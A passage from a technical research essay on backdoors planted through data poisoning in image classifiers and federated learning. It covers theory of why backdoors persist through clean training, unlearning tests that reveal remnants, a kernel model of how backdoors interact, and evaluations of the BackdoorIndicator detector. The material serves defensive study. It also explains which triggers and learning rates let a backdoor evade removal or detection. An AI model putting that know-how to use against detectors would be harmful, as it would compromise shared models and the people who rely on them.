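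Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the looseness of the earlier upper bound. For backdoors, the assumption about a shared solution matters at least as much. The table compares the backdoor example with the worst case the assumptions allow for two single-input tasks with features of length 1. In the backdoor example, the two inputs need outputs of 1 and 0.

| Angle between the features | Drift in the backdoor example | Largest drift under the assumptions |
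|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 10° | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 0° | 1 | 0 |

The two columns differ at small angles because a backdoor assigns very different labels to similar inputs. At 10°, a weight vector must have a length of at least 5.8 to output 1 for one input and 0 for the other, and at 0° no weight vector can do so. The reassuring result for very similar tasks therefore does not apply to a backdoor whose inputs look like ordinary members of another class. Such a backdoor should fade quickly, as Dai and Li's car backdoors did.

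### Treating poisoning as two tasks in sequence

Most theory of backdoors covers only the first training run. In 2024, Wang, Xian and colleagues, and separately Li and Liu, published statistical theories of how networks learn backdoors from poisoned data, but neither theory covers later training.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, model poisoning as continual learning, with a backdoor task followed by a clean task. They chose this model because they found that a network training on clean and poisoned images together learns the backdoor within about ten epochs and the main task much more slowly. To check the model, they trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for 10 epochs and then on clean data only for 100. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 91%, and the backdoor still worked on 100% of images containing its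 trigger, a small patch.

Li and Dai's striped-wall backdoor, by contrast, faded completely under ordinary training on the same dataset and type of network. The kernel account could explain the difference, because the features of the striped-wall cars probably overlap more with those of clean images than the features of patched images do. Nobody has compared the two overlaps directly.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues call a backdoor orthogonal if, for every triggered input $x_b$,

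$$\nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b)\;\perp\;(\theta_c-\theta_b)$$

where $\theta_b$ and $\theta_c$ are the parameters after the backdoor stage and the clean stage. They prove that an orthogonal backdoor survives clean training unchanged. The proof takes one line, because in a linearised network the change in output is the product of these two vectors, which the definition sets to zero. It therefore does not explain why clean training should move the parameters in such a direction.

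A further result does not assume exact orthogonality. It bounds the backdoor's loss after clean training by twice its earlier loss plus a term that grows with the overlap between clean and triggered features and with the residuals on clean data. As written, the proof needs the clean features to span the whole parameter space, which takes at least as many training examples as parameters. This contradicts the assumption that the network is overparameterised. It also rules out orthogonality, since no triggered input could then have non-zero features perpendicular to all the clean ones. The bound still holds if one chooses, as Evron and colleagues do, the solution that moves the parameters least.

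Their second property, linearity, means that a single hyperplane inside the network separates triggered inputs from clean ones. They argue informally that this hyperplane survives clean training, based on the observation that the backdoor neurons operate in the linear range of their activation function and do not conflict with the rest of the network.

### What the measurements showed

To measure orthogonality, the researchers feed the network a batch of 1,024 clean and triggered images, average the loss gradients for each kind and take the angle between the two averages. They treat about 70° as orthogonal, although that angle would still reduce the backdoor's output by 12% in the two-photograph example. The measurement also differs from the definition, which concerns individual triggered inputs and the total movement during clean training. Averaging can hide overlaps of opposite sign.

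To measure linearity, they find the 3% of neurons that contribute most to the response to poisoned images. They add random noise to these neurons' inputs and fit a linear regression that predicts the change in output from the change in input. The score is the regression's R², which is 1 for a perfectly linear response.

They then tested 14 attacks against 12 defences, and every defence failed against at least one attack. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, showing the backdoor accuracy that remained after each of four removal methods. Fine-pruning deletes suspicious neurons and retrains the network, NAD makes the network imitate the attention patterns of a cleaner one, ANP deletes neurons that are sensitive to small changes, and SEAM induces forgetting and then restores the main task.

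| Attack | Angle | Linearity | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 79° | 0.99 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Lira (learned invisible noise) | 73° | 1.00 | 60% | 100% | 22% | 2% |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 72° | 0.77 | 79% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| WaNet (warping) | 65° | 0.82 | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Instagram (colour filter) | 62° | 0.82 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 100% | 99% | 94% | 27% |
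| Composite (combination of ordinary objects) | 43° | 0.68 | 91% | 94% | 95% | 52% |

The two attacks with the smallest angles were the hardest to remove, but the pattern is otherwise weak. The Instagram filter has almost the same angle as Reflection, and all four methods removed it. Lira scored high on both measures but survived two of the four methods. Three methods that inspect a whole model for signs of a backdoor missed five attacks completely, four of which had linearity scores below 0.9.

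Changing one attack at a time gives better evidence. When the researchers trained a patch backdoor to assign its target label with less confidence, the angle fell from 79° to 66° and the backdoor accuracy left after NAD rose from 2% to 18%. When they limited the patch to images of one class, the angle fell to about 50° or less, and in one case half the backdoor accuracy survived fine-pruning. Varying the share of poisoned images from 1% to 50% made little difference.

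The defences mostly removed the orthogonal backdoors and left the entangled ones, so these results do not show that orthogonal backdoors last longer and, if anything, suggest the opposite. The likely reason is that a targeted defence can remove a backdoor in separate directions without harming the main task, even though honest training should weaken it little. Testing whether the angle predicts lifespan would require training all 14 backdoored models further on clean data alone, as the researchers did for the patch.

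### Forgetting a backdoor on purpose

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a third task, erasing the backdoor. It defines unlearning as complete when the repaired network gives the same outputs as a never-poisoned network on both clean and triggered inputs. Low backdoor accuracy is a weaker condition, because a network can stop choosing the target label but still be close to choosing it.

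According to their main proposition, an unlearning task in a linearised network should have gradients parallel to the change that the attack made to the parameters, so that training reverses it, and perpendicular to the change that the clean task made. These conditions are a useful guide but do not exactly match the definition. Part of the attacker's change may have no effect on the outputs for either clean or triggered inputs, so it does not need to be reversed. Gradients perpendicular to the clean task's total change also do not guarantee that every clean output stays the same.

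Honest federated training meets these conditions poorly, so it may push backdoor accuracy down without removing the backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues tested for such remnants. They removed ten backdoors from a ResNet-18 by various methods, then fine-tuned each repaired network for a few epochs on data that included a small number of poisoned images. The same fine-tuning largely fails to implant a backdoor in a clean network. The table gives average backdoor accuracy.

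| Removal method | After removal | After brief retuning |
|---|---|---|
| SAU (trains on adversarial images) | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| BTI-DBF (reconstructs the trigger) | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| ANP (deletes sensitive neurons) | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| PAM (designed to resist retuning) | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU, their own method | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on real triggered images | 0.4% | 10.0% |

BI-BAU approximates the ideal unlearning task with images that still show their true class but that the poisoned network classifies as the target label. The stronger removal also lowered clean accuracy, from 89.9% to 85.6% in a comparison over eight attacks, which the researchers attribute to overlap between the clean and backdoor tasks. Overlap may also explain the one conspicuous failure of fine-tuning on real triggered images. That fine-tuning cut the Reflection backdoor's success rate to 2.6%, but retuning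 brought it back to 70.8%.

A lifespan measures only the first of these two columns. If honest training leaves similar remnants, a backdoor that has dropped below the threshold could return after a few malicious updates. Repeating the retuning test on federated models after a backdoor has faded would show how much of the backdoor honest training removes.

### Protecting old knowledge protects the backdoor too

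Continual-learning systems often include methods to prevent forgetting, such as replaying old data or penalising changes to important parameters. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound under which such methods also protect a backdoor. The paper studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph over a sequence of tasks, with an attacker who can interfere only during the first task.

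Let $L_{cl}$ be the loss on clean data from the first task, $L_{bd}$ the loss on triggered inputs with the target label, and $\Phi = L_{bd} - L_{cl}$ the gap between them. The parameters are $\theta_1$ after the poisoned first task and $\theta_t$ after *t* − 1 honest updates $\Delta\theta_i$. The bound is

$$L_{bd}(\theta_t) \le L_{cl}(\theta_1) + \delta_{cl} + \Phi(\theta_1) + \beta\sum_i\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert^2 + (C + 2\beta D_t)\sum_i\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert$$

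Here $D_t$ is the furthest that the parameters get from $\theta_{cl}$, the clean model before poisoning. The constant *C* is an upper limit on the difference between the gradients of the two losses at $\theta_{cl}$. The bound relies on five assumptions:

- Both losses are smooth, with gradients that change by at most β per unit of distance.
- The trigger changes the network's internal representations and gradients by a limited amount.
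- The trigger's effect stays similar from one layer to the next.
- The trigger has few nodes and connections, and its features are limited in size.
- Later updates raise the clean loss on the first task by at most $\delta_{cl}$ in total.

If the old clean loss stays low and the gap between it and the backdoor loss changes slowly, the backdoor loss must stay low too.

The bound guarantees less the further the parameters move. The terms $L_{cl}(\theta_1)$ and $\Phi(\theta_1)$ add up to the backdoor loss just after the attack, and the remaining terms on the right limit how much that loss can rise later. Suppose that *C* and β are both 1 and that the model starts very close to $\theta_{cl}$. If 100 equal updates in one direction cover a total distance of 0.1, the remaining terms allow the backdoor loss to rise by about 0.12. If the updates cover a distance of 1, the terms allow a rise of about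 3, which is more than the loss of 2.3 from guessing among ten classes.

The constant *C* is unlikely to be small, because it must be at least as large as the difference between the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses. Before poisoning, the clean loss is near its minimum and has a small gradient, while the backdoor loss is high and has a large one. Li, Zhao and colleagues rely on this contrast in another theorem. The guarantee therefore comes mainly from limited movement.

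Their experiments also show that protecting clean knowledge does not by itself preserve every backdoor. On a dataset with 35 tasks of two classes each, they planted eight older graph backdoors in a system that replays old data. When the system knew which task a test input came from, final backdoor accuracy was 50–55%, about the same as guessing between two classes. When it had to choose among all the classes, accuracy was about 3%. Their own backdoor, which they designed to have gradients compatible with the clean task, remained at about 99% in both cases.

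This points to a second way for a backdoor to last. Honest updates do not affect an orthogonal backdoor, but they help preserve a compatible one, because updates that lower the clean loss tend to lower the backdoor loss too. *BadCLIP++* required a similar agreement between gradients for its bound on fine-tuning.

The assumption about clean loss is reasonable. Federated training usually has no special protection against forgetting, but clients keep training on the main task, which has much the same effect as replaying old data. The movement terms also fit earlier observations that backdoors tend to last longer if they are planted late in training, when updates are small, or if FedProx penalizes movement. But over hundreds of rounds, the total movement is probably too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

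### Moving the theory to federated training

None of these theorems covers federated averaging. In Evron and colleagues' model, fitting a client's data exactly removes every part of the attacker's change that those data can detect. Sun and colleagues' recursion has the same effect after very many local steps. When clients train in turn, each removal applies to the whole model, but when the server averages the clients' models, each removal is scaled down to that client's share of the average. Suppose that only one client in ten has data that detect the attacker's change. Training in turn erases the change the first time that client trains, whereas averaging removes a tenth of what remains each round and leaves about half after seven rounds.

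Changing participants turn the honest task into a random sequence of different tasks. The closest result is Evron and colleagues' theorem on random order, in which every task has the same chance of coming next. After *k* tasks, expected forgetting is at most

$$\frac{9\,(d - r_{\text{avg}})}{k}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters and $r_{\text{avg}}$ is the average number of independent directions in a task's data. The theorem says little about a backdoor whose author has left, because it assumes that every task keeps coming back. It fits an attacker who continues to take part better. Even then, a ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so the bound would drop below 1, the largest forgetting possible under the assumptions, only after roughly 100 million tasks. Evron and colleagues believe that the dependence on *d* can probably be removed.

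The number of local steps affects both where honest training ends up and how fast it gets there. Suppose two clients train one parameter. The first client's loss has its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 1, and the second's has its minimum at 1 and a curvature of 0.1. Their combined loss is lowest at about 0.09, and averaging after every small step leads to that value. If both clients instead train to convergence in every round, the average is 0.5. The continual-learning theorems treat the solution of each later task as given, but in federated training the solution depends on the training schedule.

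Another problem is that the linearised network assumes fixed features. This may be a fair approximation for a few rounds after an attack on a nearly converged model, but features can change over hundreds of rounds, as they did in Doan and colleagues' experiments on digits. The linearised network also omits drift in the stored BN statistics.

A simulation could show how long the approximation holds. When the attacker stops, the experimenter would compute the tangent kernel between triggered images and each client's data, then multiply it by the residuals to predict how the backdoor's output will change in the next round. They would compare predicted and actual changes round by round, with the BN statistics held fixed, to see when the prediction fails. Recomputing the kernel in every round would then show whether changing features were the cause.

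## Can one formula explain both maintenance and collision?

Since Li and Dai called for a theory in 2024, work building on their detector seems to have explained the maintaining effect only in words, sometimes with supporting measurements. Li and colleagues describe a shared out-of-distribution region, and Dai and colleagues provide gradient counts. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that a backdoor lasts if its task is clearly separate from the main task, because honest clients' weights then have little influence on it. The theories of Fenaux and colleagues and Seddik and colleagues concern how a backdoor enters and leaves a model, but do not address how a second backdoor affects the first.

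Hayase and Oh (2022) derived a formula in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* to study how a few poisoned images can plant a backdoor during ordinary training. With a different starting point, the same algebra describes how a client's training affects a task that the server planted earlier. The model below uses standard kernel regression to illustrate both effects, but it is not an established theory of either.

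### Deriving the formula

The model is a linearised network trained to convergence with squared loss. It has one output score per class and assigns each image to the class with the highest score. The server has planted an indicator image *i* with some label, and we want to know the network's score for that label on *i*. An honest client trains on benign images *b*, while a malicious client also trains on a poisoned image *p*.

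Let $f_b$ be the model after benign training alone, which gives every benign image its correct score. Adding *p* changes it as follows.

1. The benign scores must stay as they are, so the parameters can move only in directions perpendicular to the features of every benign image.
2. Part of φ(*p*), the feature vector of *p*, is a combination of benign features. Subtracting that part leaves a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The shortest move that fits *p* is along this remainder, and gradient descent on a linear model ends at the nearest solution.
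3. The move must be long enough to take the score of *p* from $f_b(p)$ to the value its label requires, $y_p$.
4. The same move changes the score of *i* in proportion to the overlap between the remainder and the features of *i*.

The result is

$$f_{b,p}(i) - f_b(i) = \frac{k_b(i,p)}{k_b(p,p)}\,\big(y_p - f_b(p)\big)$$

$$k_b(i,p) = k(i,p) - k(i,b)\,K_{bb}^{-1}\,k(b,p)$$

Here *k* is the tangent kernel and $K_{bb}$ is the matrix of its values between benign images. The residual similarity $k_b(i,p)$ is the similarity between *i* and *p* that remains after removing everything they share with benign data. The formula requires $k_b(p,p) > 0$. Otherwise the features of *p* are a combination of benign features, and the network can't change the score of *p* without changing benign scores. With several poisoned images, the ratio becomes a matrix product, and the images can reinforce or offset one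 another.

Hayase and Oh's equation has the same form, but their network learns everything from scratch, so their $f_b$ contains no planted task. Other papers contain the remaining parts of the formula. A lemma by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues covers the honest part, which is the change from the planted model to $f_b$. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (Chung, Chou and colleagues, 2023) splits a kernel into a shared part and a perpendicular remainder in the same way. That paper is about how backdoors survive when someone compresses a training set into a few synthetic images, so its split is relative to those images instead of benign data.

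### A worked example

Suppose that images have four features and that there is one image of each kind:

- The benign image *b* is (1, 0, 0, 0).
- The indicator image *i* is (1, 1, 1, 0).
- The poisoned image *p* is (1, 1, 0, 0).

All three share the first feature. Only the two unusual images have the second, and only the indicator has the third. The fourth will be used for a different trigger.

After planting, the weights for the indicator's label are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). They give the indicator *i* a score of 1, as the server intended, but they also give *b* a score of 1/3 when it should have 0. Honest training corrects this by setting the first weight to zero, which lowers the score of *i* from 1 to 2/3 and the score of *p* from 2/3 to 1/3.

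The ordinary similarity of *i* and *p* is 2, of which 1 comes from the feature they share with *b*. The residual similarity is therefore 2 − 1 = 1. The same subtraction gives $k_b(p,p)$ = 1, so the ratio is 1. If the attacker gives *p* the indicator's label, *p*'s score has to rise from 0.33 to 1, and the indicator's score rises by the same 0.67. If the attacker gives *p* another label, *p*'s score has to fall from 0.33 to 0, and the indicator's score falls by the same 0.33.

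| Client's training data | Final score of *i* for its planted label |
|---|---|
| *b* only | 0.67 |
| *b*, and *p* with the same label | 1.33 |
| *b*, and *p* with another label | 0.33 |
| *b*, and *p* = (1, 0, 0, 1) with either label | 0.67 |

In the last row, the attacker's trigger has a feature of its own and shares only the benign feature with the indicator. The residual similarity is zero, so the attack does not affect the indicator's score, and a detector that relies on that score could not tell the attacker from an honest client.

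Intermediate cases are more likely in practice. If *p* is (1, 1, 0, 1), which has both the shared unusual feature and a private one, the ratio is 0.5 and the indicator ends at 1.00 or 0.50, depending on the label. If the private feature is three times as strong, the ratio drops to 0.1 and the indicator ends at 0.73 or 0.63, close to the honest client's 0.67.

### Comparison with the two effects

One equation thus produces changes in both directions. The attacker's label enters it only through $y_p$, so if two runs differ only in this label, their indicator scores should differ by exactly the ratio, which is 1 here (1.33 − 0.33 = 1).

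Pairs of backdoors with the same trigger are a special case. If *i* and *p* have the same features, the ratio is 1 and the indicator takes on the score that the attacker chose for *p*, which is the strongest possible interaction. This may be why Li and colleagues list restored BN statistics as a condition for interactions between different triggers but not between identical ones.

For different triggers, the rule about labels holds only if the residual similarity is positive. This condition corresponds to the "shared out-of-distribution region" in the verbal explanation. If *p* were (1, −1, 0, 0), its residual similarity to *i* would be −1, and training *p* to the indicator's label would push the indicator's score down to −0.67. The model therefore allows for the exceptions that Li and Dai warned about when the residual similarity is not positive.

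A fall from 0.67 to 0.33 can account for the near-total loss of accuracy in the collision experiments, because accuracy depends on which class has the highest score and the formula applies to each class separately. Suppose the server planted *i* as "bird", *b* is a car, and each image's scores initially add up to 1.

| Client's training data | Bird | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as planted) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
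| *b* only | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| *b*, and *p* labelled "bird" | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| *b*, and *p* labelled "truck" | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1 |

In the last row, the indicator image changes class mostly because its "truck" score rises by 1. In this model, collision works more by raising the new label's score than by lowering the old label's. The image would change class even if the old label's score had stayed the same.

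The model also suggests that "maintaining" may be the wrong word, because the second backdoor adds new weights that happen to raise the score of *i* too, rather than protecting the old ones. If the server had planted nothing and all the weights had started at zero, the attack would still have given *i* a score of 1.0, compared with 1.33 after planting. This could explain why attackers who first erased the indicator task still triggered Li and Dai's detector about half the time.

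The order of training matters in the model, as it does in real networks. The weights (0, 0, 1, 0) give *i* a score of 1 and both *b* and *p* a score of 0, so one network can give all three images the required scores. The attacker's training doesn't reach these weights because *i* is absent from its data. Chung and colleagues define a "conflict loss" that measures how badly one model fits benign and triggered data together. Here, a model trained on all three images without a weight penalty would have zero conflict loss, but the backdoors would still collide when planted in sequence.

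Li, He and colleagues planted ten triggers with different targets at once, and most of them worked. *Act in Collusion* (2024) extends this to federated training, with coordinated attackers planting three backdoors with different targets. The backdoors' average success rate was above 92% at the end of the attack on every dataset tested. The attack combines specially designed triggers with a second component for preserving all the backdoors, which suggests that coexistence took some effort. Either low residual similarity between the triggers or continued training on all of them would prevent collision in the model.

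### Forgetting and retention

The model can accommodate both an indicator task that honest clients forget and a watermark that they retain, because honest and malicious training contribute separate terms. If $f_0$ is the planted model, a client's final score for *i* is

$$f_0(i) + k(i,b)\,K_{bb}^{-1}\,\big(y_b - f_0(b)\big) + \frac{k_b(i,p)}{k_b(p,p)}\,\big(y_p - f_b(p)\big)$$

The middle term is the change from honest training. It is large if the planted task has disturbed the benign scores and the planted images share features with benign ones. A planted task can disturb the benign scores very little, and use images that share few features with benign ones, but still have a high residual similarity to an attacker's trigger.

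The middle term should be small for the watermark, because the server trains on triggered images together with untriggered copies, nearly all of which have other labels. Suppose that *b* is (1, 0, 0), an untriggered character is (1, 1, 0) and its triggered copy is (1, 1, 1). If the server starts from zero weights and trains only the triggered copy to a score of 1, the weights become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and honest training then lowers the score to 0.67. If the server also trains the untriggered character to a score of 0, the weights become (0, 0, 1). The watermark then depends only on the trigger, so honest training has nothing to correct and the score stays at 1. This is consistent with the result for the honest client whose training scrambled the labels of untriggered characters but left the watermark working.

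An attack can still destroy this watermark if its trigger shares the third feature. With *p* = (1, 0, 1) and another label, the watermark's score falls from 1 to 0. All eighteen combinations of watermark and attack trigger worked for Li and colleagues. If the model is right, even triggers that look quite different, such as a warped image and a striped wall, must therefore share something inside the network that ordinary photographs lack. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

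Random labels are harder to explain with the model. Suppose the server plants two characters, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with the same *b* as before. Honest training reduces their scores for the target label from 1 to 0.33 if both have that label, but if only the first has it, its score falls only to 0.67. Different labels force the network to rely on the features that distinguish the two characters, which benign photographs don't contain. Random labels should therefore make a planted task more durable, whereas memorised details are usually thought to be fragile. If experiments confirm that memorised details are fragile, the cause must be something the model omits, most likely changes in the features during training.

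As in the two-photograph example, honest training stops weakening the backdoor before erasing it completely. This may be why the most persistent backdoor that Kaur and colleagues planted never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack, although slow decay or the classifier's ordinary mistakes could also explain this.

### What the model leaves out

**Few training steps.** Real clients make only a few passes through their data, while the formula describes the end of training. After a single gradient step on *b* and *p* together, with half the squared error as the loss, the indicator's score changes by

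$$\eta\,\big[k(i,b)\,(y_b - f_0(b)) + k(i,p)\,(y_p - f_0(p))\big]$$

The ordinary similarity *k* has replaced the residual similarity. Even the private trigger (1, 0, 0, 1) now affects the indicator, because training on the benign image has not yet cancelled the feature that the trigger and indicator share. With η = 0.25, the indicator's score is 0.92 for an honest client. With the private trigger, it is 1.08 if the labels match and 0.83 if they don't. The interactions that detectors rely on may therefore arise partly because local training is short. At convergence, the formula no longer contains the learning rate, so it can't explain why the indicator task fades faster when attackers use a higher rate.

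With cross-entropy loss, the residual is the label minus the predicted probability. A single step moves the scores in the same directions as it would under squared loss. But the scores have no fixed values to converge to, so the model's numerical predictions for squared loss don't apply.

**Changing features.** Hayase and Oh ran experiments that give some idea of how far a fixed kernel can be trusted. They trained a large image network to tell trucks from deer and used the kernel to design poisoned images for a trigger of faint stripes. They compared backdoor accuracy in the kernel model and the real network, and also tried ordinary poisoned images.

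| Poisoned images | Designed images, kernel model | Designed images, real network | Ordinary images, real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 93% | 35% | 8% |
| 10 | 95% | 72% | 21% |
| 30 | 96% | 91% | 50% |

The kernel model's predictions were badly wrong for a single poisoned image, the case the formula describes. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because an optimiser had tuned the images to exploit the kernel. With 10 or 30 images, the kernel predicted well which images would work.

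Backdoor accuracy depended on when the kernel was computed. The 72% came from a kernel computed after the network had trained on clean data. With ten images designed from a kernel computed at random initial weights, accuracy was 11%, and with the kernel of an infinitely wide network it was 23%. Tests of the formula on federated models should therefore compute the kernel from the model that the server sends out.

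*A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) also supports the role of similarity. It uses a tangent-kernel analysis to explain why some poisoned images work better than others. In this analysis, confidence in the target label rises when poisoned training images resemble the triggered test images, and also when they resemble their own benign originals. The first condition raises the numerator of the ratio, and the second lowers the denominator. Hayase and Oh likewise found that their optimiser made the trigger fainter when it had fewer images to work with. Both papers study how one backdoor is planted, so they support the formula's components but not its application to two backdoors.

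Hayase and Oh's network had no batch normalization (BN) layers. For a network that has them, a test of the formula should use measurements made with the restored BN statistics. When Li and colleagues planted a watermark on handwritten digits outside federated learning and did not restore the statistics, they could no longer distinguish the effect of honest fine-tuning from that of planting a backdoor.

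Omitting averaging is less serious for a single round. The output of an averaged linear model is the average of the clients' outputs, so nine honest clients at 0.67 and one attacker at 1.33 produce a global score of 0.73. Both detectors also inspect the clients' models before averaging. But over many rounds, each client's data determine a different residual similarity, and the worked example has only one benign image.

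### Measurements that could refute it

The most direct test would be to compute the ratio before a client trains, predict the change in each indicator image's score, and compare it with the actual change. Hayase and Oh point out that the computation needed for kernel predictions grows with the cube of the number of data points, which rules out very large datasets, but it is manageable for one client. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a client among 100 holds 500 on average, and ten scores per image give a kernel matrix with 5,000 rows.

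The experimenter should hold the batch normalization statistics fixed and start with long local training, where the formula ought to work best. If the predicted changes had the wrong sign about as often as the right one, residual similarity would not explain the interaction between backdoors. If the signs were right but the sizes were wrong, the cause might be the loss function or changing features. Repeating the test with squared loss would help show which.

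Several cheaper experiments would test particular predictions:

| Experiment | Prediction | Result that would count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both triggers and change only the second backdoor's label | The two final scores of *i* differ by the computed ratio | A difference unrelated to the ratio |
| Choose a trigger with almost no residual similarity to the indicator | No effect after long local training, whichever label it has | Maintenance or collision as strong as with other triggers |
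| Find a pair with negative residual similarity and give both the same label | The second backdoor weakens the first | The second backdoor preserves the first |
| Plant the watermark without the untriggered copies | Honest clients lose more of it | No change |
| Train on the second backdoor with nothing planted | Images with high residual similarity to the trigger still get the attacker's label | No relation to similarity |

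Li, He and colleagues' three labelling schemes would suit the first test. Repeating their sequential runs under each scheme would show how much of the overwriting depends on the labels.

Existing detection results offer another check. When attackers started late in training and used the standard method on CIFAR-10, Li and Dai's detector caught 99% of malicious updates when the trigger was a pixel pattern, 86% for striped walls, 84% for blended noise and 73% for edge-case images. If the detection rate depends mainly on how much each backdoor raises the indicator's score, then multiplying the computed ratios by the remaining error $y_p - f_b(p)$ should rank the four triggers in the same order.

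## What would a theory have to tell the designer of a detector?

A server that plants a task in the global model has to choose the images, their labels, the amount of training and a threshold before it knows anything about the attack. Li and Dai made most of these choices by trial for BackdoorIndicator, as did Li and colleagues for *Coward*. A theory would help designers if it could predict how far apart the scores of honest and malicious clients will be, using only what the server knows in advance.

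### How BackdoorIndicator works

The server first collects OOD images (800 by default) whose true classes do not occur in the main task. Li and Dai took them from CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The server gives each image a random label from the main task, because it doesn't know which label an attacker will target. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The server saves the global model's BN statistics.
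2. It trains the model on the planted images for 200 iterations. The loss includes a penalty, weighted by λ = 0.1, on the distance from the original global model. This protects accuracy on the main task.
3. It saves the new BN statistics, puts the original ones back and sends the model to the selected clients.
4. The clients train on their own data and return their updates.
5. The server puts the BN statistics from step 3 into each returned model and calculates the client's score:

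$$s = \max_{y}\ \frac{\text{planted images with label } y \text{ that the model classifies as } y}{\text{planted images with label } y}$$

6. It rejects every client whose score reaches the threshold, which is 95% for CIFAR-10 and 85% for CIFAR-100. It adds the average of the remaining updates to the planted model.

Taking the maximum in step 5 lets one planted task cover every possible target label. The server also treats the label with the highest share as the attacker's target.

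### How much it catches

For 250 rounds of the main CIFAR-10 experiments, one of the ten clients in each round was malicious. The clients' data were very uneven (α = 0.2). Li and Dai tested four triggers with each of four attack methods: ordinary training, Neurotoxin, Chameleon and PGD, which limits how far the malicious model moves. The table summarises the sixteen combinations for each starting round.

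| Attack begins in round | Average true positive rate | Range | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 64% | 17–95% | 29% |
| 800 | 74% | 50–96% | 23% |
| 1,200 | 80% | 64–99% | 21% |

BackdoorIndicator had a higher true positive rate than the five rival detectors in every combination. It did best against an ordinary pixel-pattern attack from round 1,200, catching 99.2% of malicious updates and rejecting 15.0% of honest ones. It did worst against two Chameleon attacks from round 400, catching 16.8% of malicious updates for the striped-wall backdoor and 28.0% for the edge-case backdoor. The striped-wall attack did little harm, because its backdoor reached only about 20% accuracy with or without the detector.

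Across twelve combinations on CIFAR-100, true positive rates ranged from 77% to 100% and false positive rates from 16% to 24%. Final backdoor accuracy was about 10% or less. The false positive rate also varied with network design. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, it was 10.5% with VGG16 and 38.0% with ResNet34.

With nine honest clients and one attacker, even a detector with a false positive rate of 21% rejects more honest updates than malicious ones, about 1.9 versus 0.8 per round. These rejections lowered main-task accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points in Li and Dai's experiments. But rejecting honest updates also gives a missed attacker more weight in the average. FLAME, one of the rival detectors, missed almost every malicious update while rejecting about 44% of the honest ones. This raises the attacker's share of the average from 10% to about 17%, and backdoor accuracy often ended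 up higher than with no defence.

An attack can do much more damage even when the detector's true positive rate barely changes. With fairly even data (α = 0.9), raising the attacker's learning rate from 0.025 to 0.055 lowered the true positive rate only from 92% to 90%, but final backdoor accuracy rose from 13% to 56%. About 26 of the 250 malicious updates got past the detector at the higher rate, and each presumably moved the model further than an update at the lower rate would have.

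A model can also be well protected when detection is poor. When a Neurotoxin attack with a blended trigger began in round 400, the detector caught only 44% of the updates, yet backdoor accuracy ended at 26%. Li and Dai say this is because backdoors are hard to insert into a model far from convergence, even without a defence. But the same attack reached 79% backdoor accuracy with no defence. More likely, the planting itself suppressed the backdoor, as TrojanDam's randomly labelled images do.

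### Attacks that start early and last longer

Dai and colleagues, who include both inventors of BackdoorIndicator, tested it against longer attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks began in round 430, when the global model was only about 78% accurate, and most lasted 600 rounds. The server also clipped large updates. The table gives final backdoor accuracy for Neurotoxin attacks and for PFedBA, an attack that optimises its trigger.

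| Backdoor | Clipping only | Clipping and BackdoorIndicator |
|---|---|---|
| Striped walls | 64% | 52% |
| Blended noise | 79% | 47% |
| Edge-case | 67% | 19% |
| TaCT (a trigger that works on images of one class) | 95% | 2% |
| PFedBA, after 100 rounds | 97% | 97% |

The detector contained edge-case backdoors much better than the striped-wall backdoor, even though Li and Dai had found edge-case backdoors the hardest to detect on average. The two studies used different data splits and attack lengths, and nobody has a formula for converting one result into the other.

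A higher learning rate again helped the attacker. With a blended trigger and α = 0.5, backdoor accuracy with the detector was 43%, 67% and 80% at learning rates of 0.01, 0.025 and 0.04. With clipping alone it was 73%, 82% and 88%, so the detector helped less as the learning rate rose. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's training gradually erasing the indicator task.

Detection may be difficult in early rounds because honest updates are larger and differ more from one another. Li and Dai use this to explain why the false positive rate falls later in training. By then, honest clients have more similar effects on the planted task, so it is easier to place a threshold between them and the attacker.

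### Settings found by trial

Li and Dai also varied one setting at a time, using a pixel-pattern attack from round 1,200 and averaging five runs. The results are hard to compare directly because both error rates change at once. The last column below therefore estimates the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%, assuming that honest and malicious scores follow bell curves of equal width. With Φ as the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the estimate is

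$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) - 1.645\big)$$

| Setting | True positive rate | False positive rate | Estimate at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95.6% | 22.4% | 79% |
| Images from a varied collection of 300,000 | 95.8% | 19.0% | 83% |
| Handwritten characters | 93.0% | 32.3% | 61% |
| Random noise | 90.0% | 41.3% | 44% |
| 100 images | 96.6% | 53.2% | 54% |
| 200 images | 88.6% | 23.5% | 61% |
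| 1,100 images | 96.2% | 19.3% | 84% |
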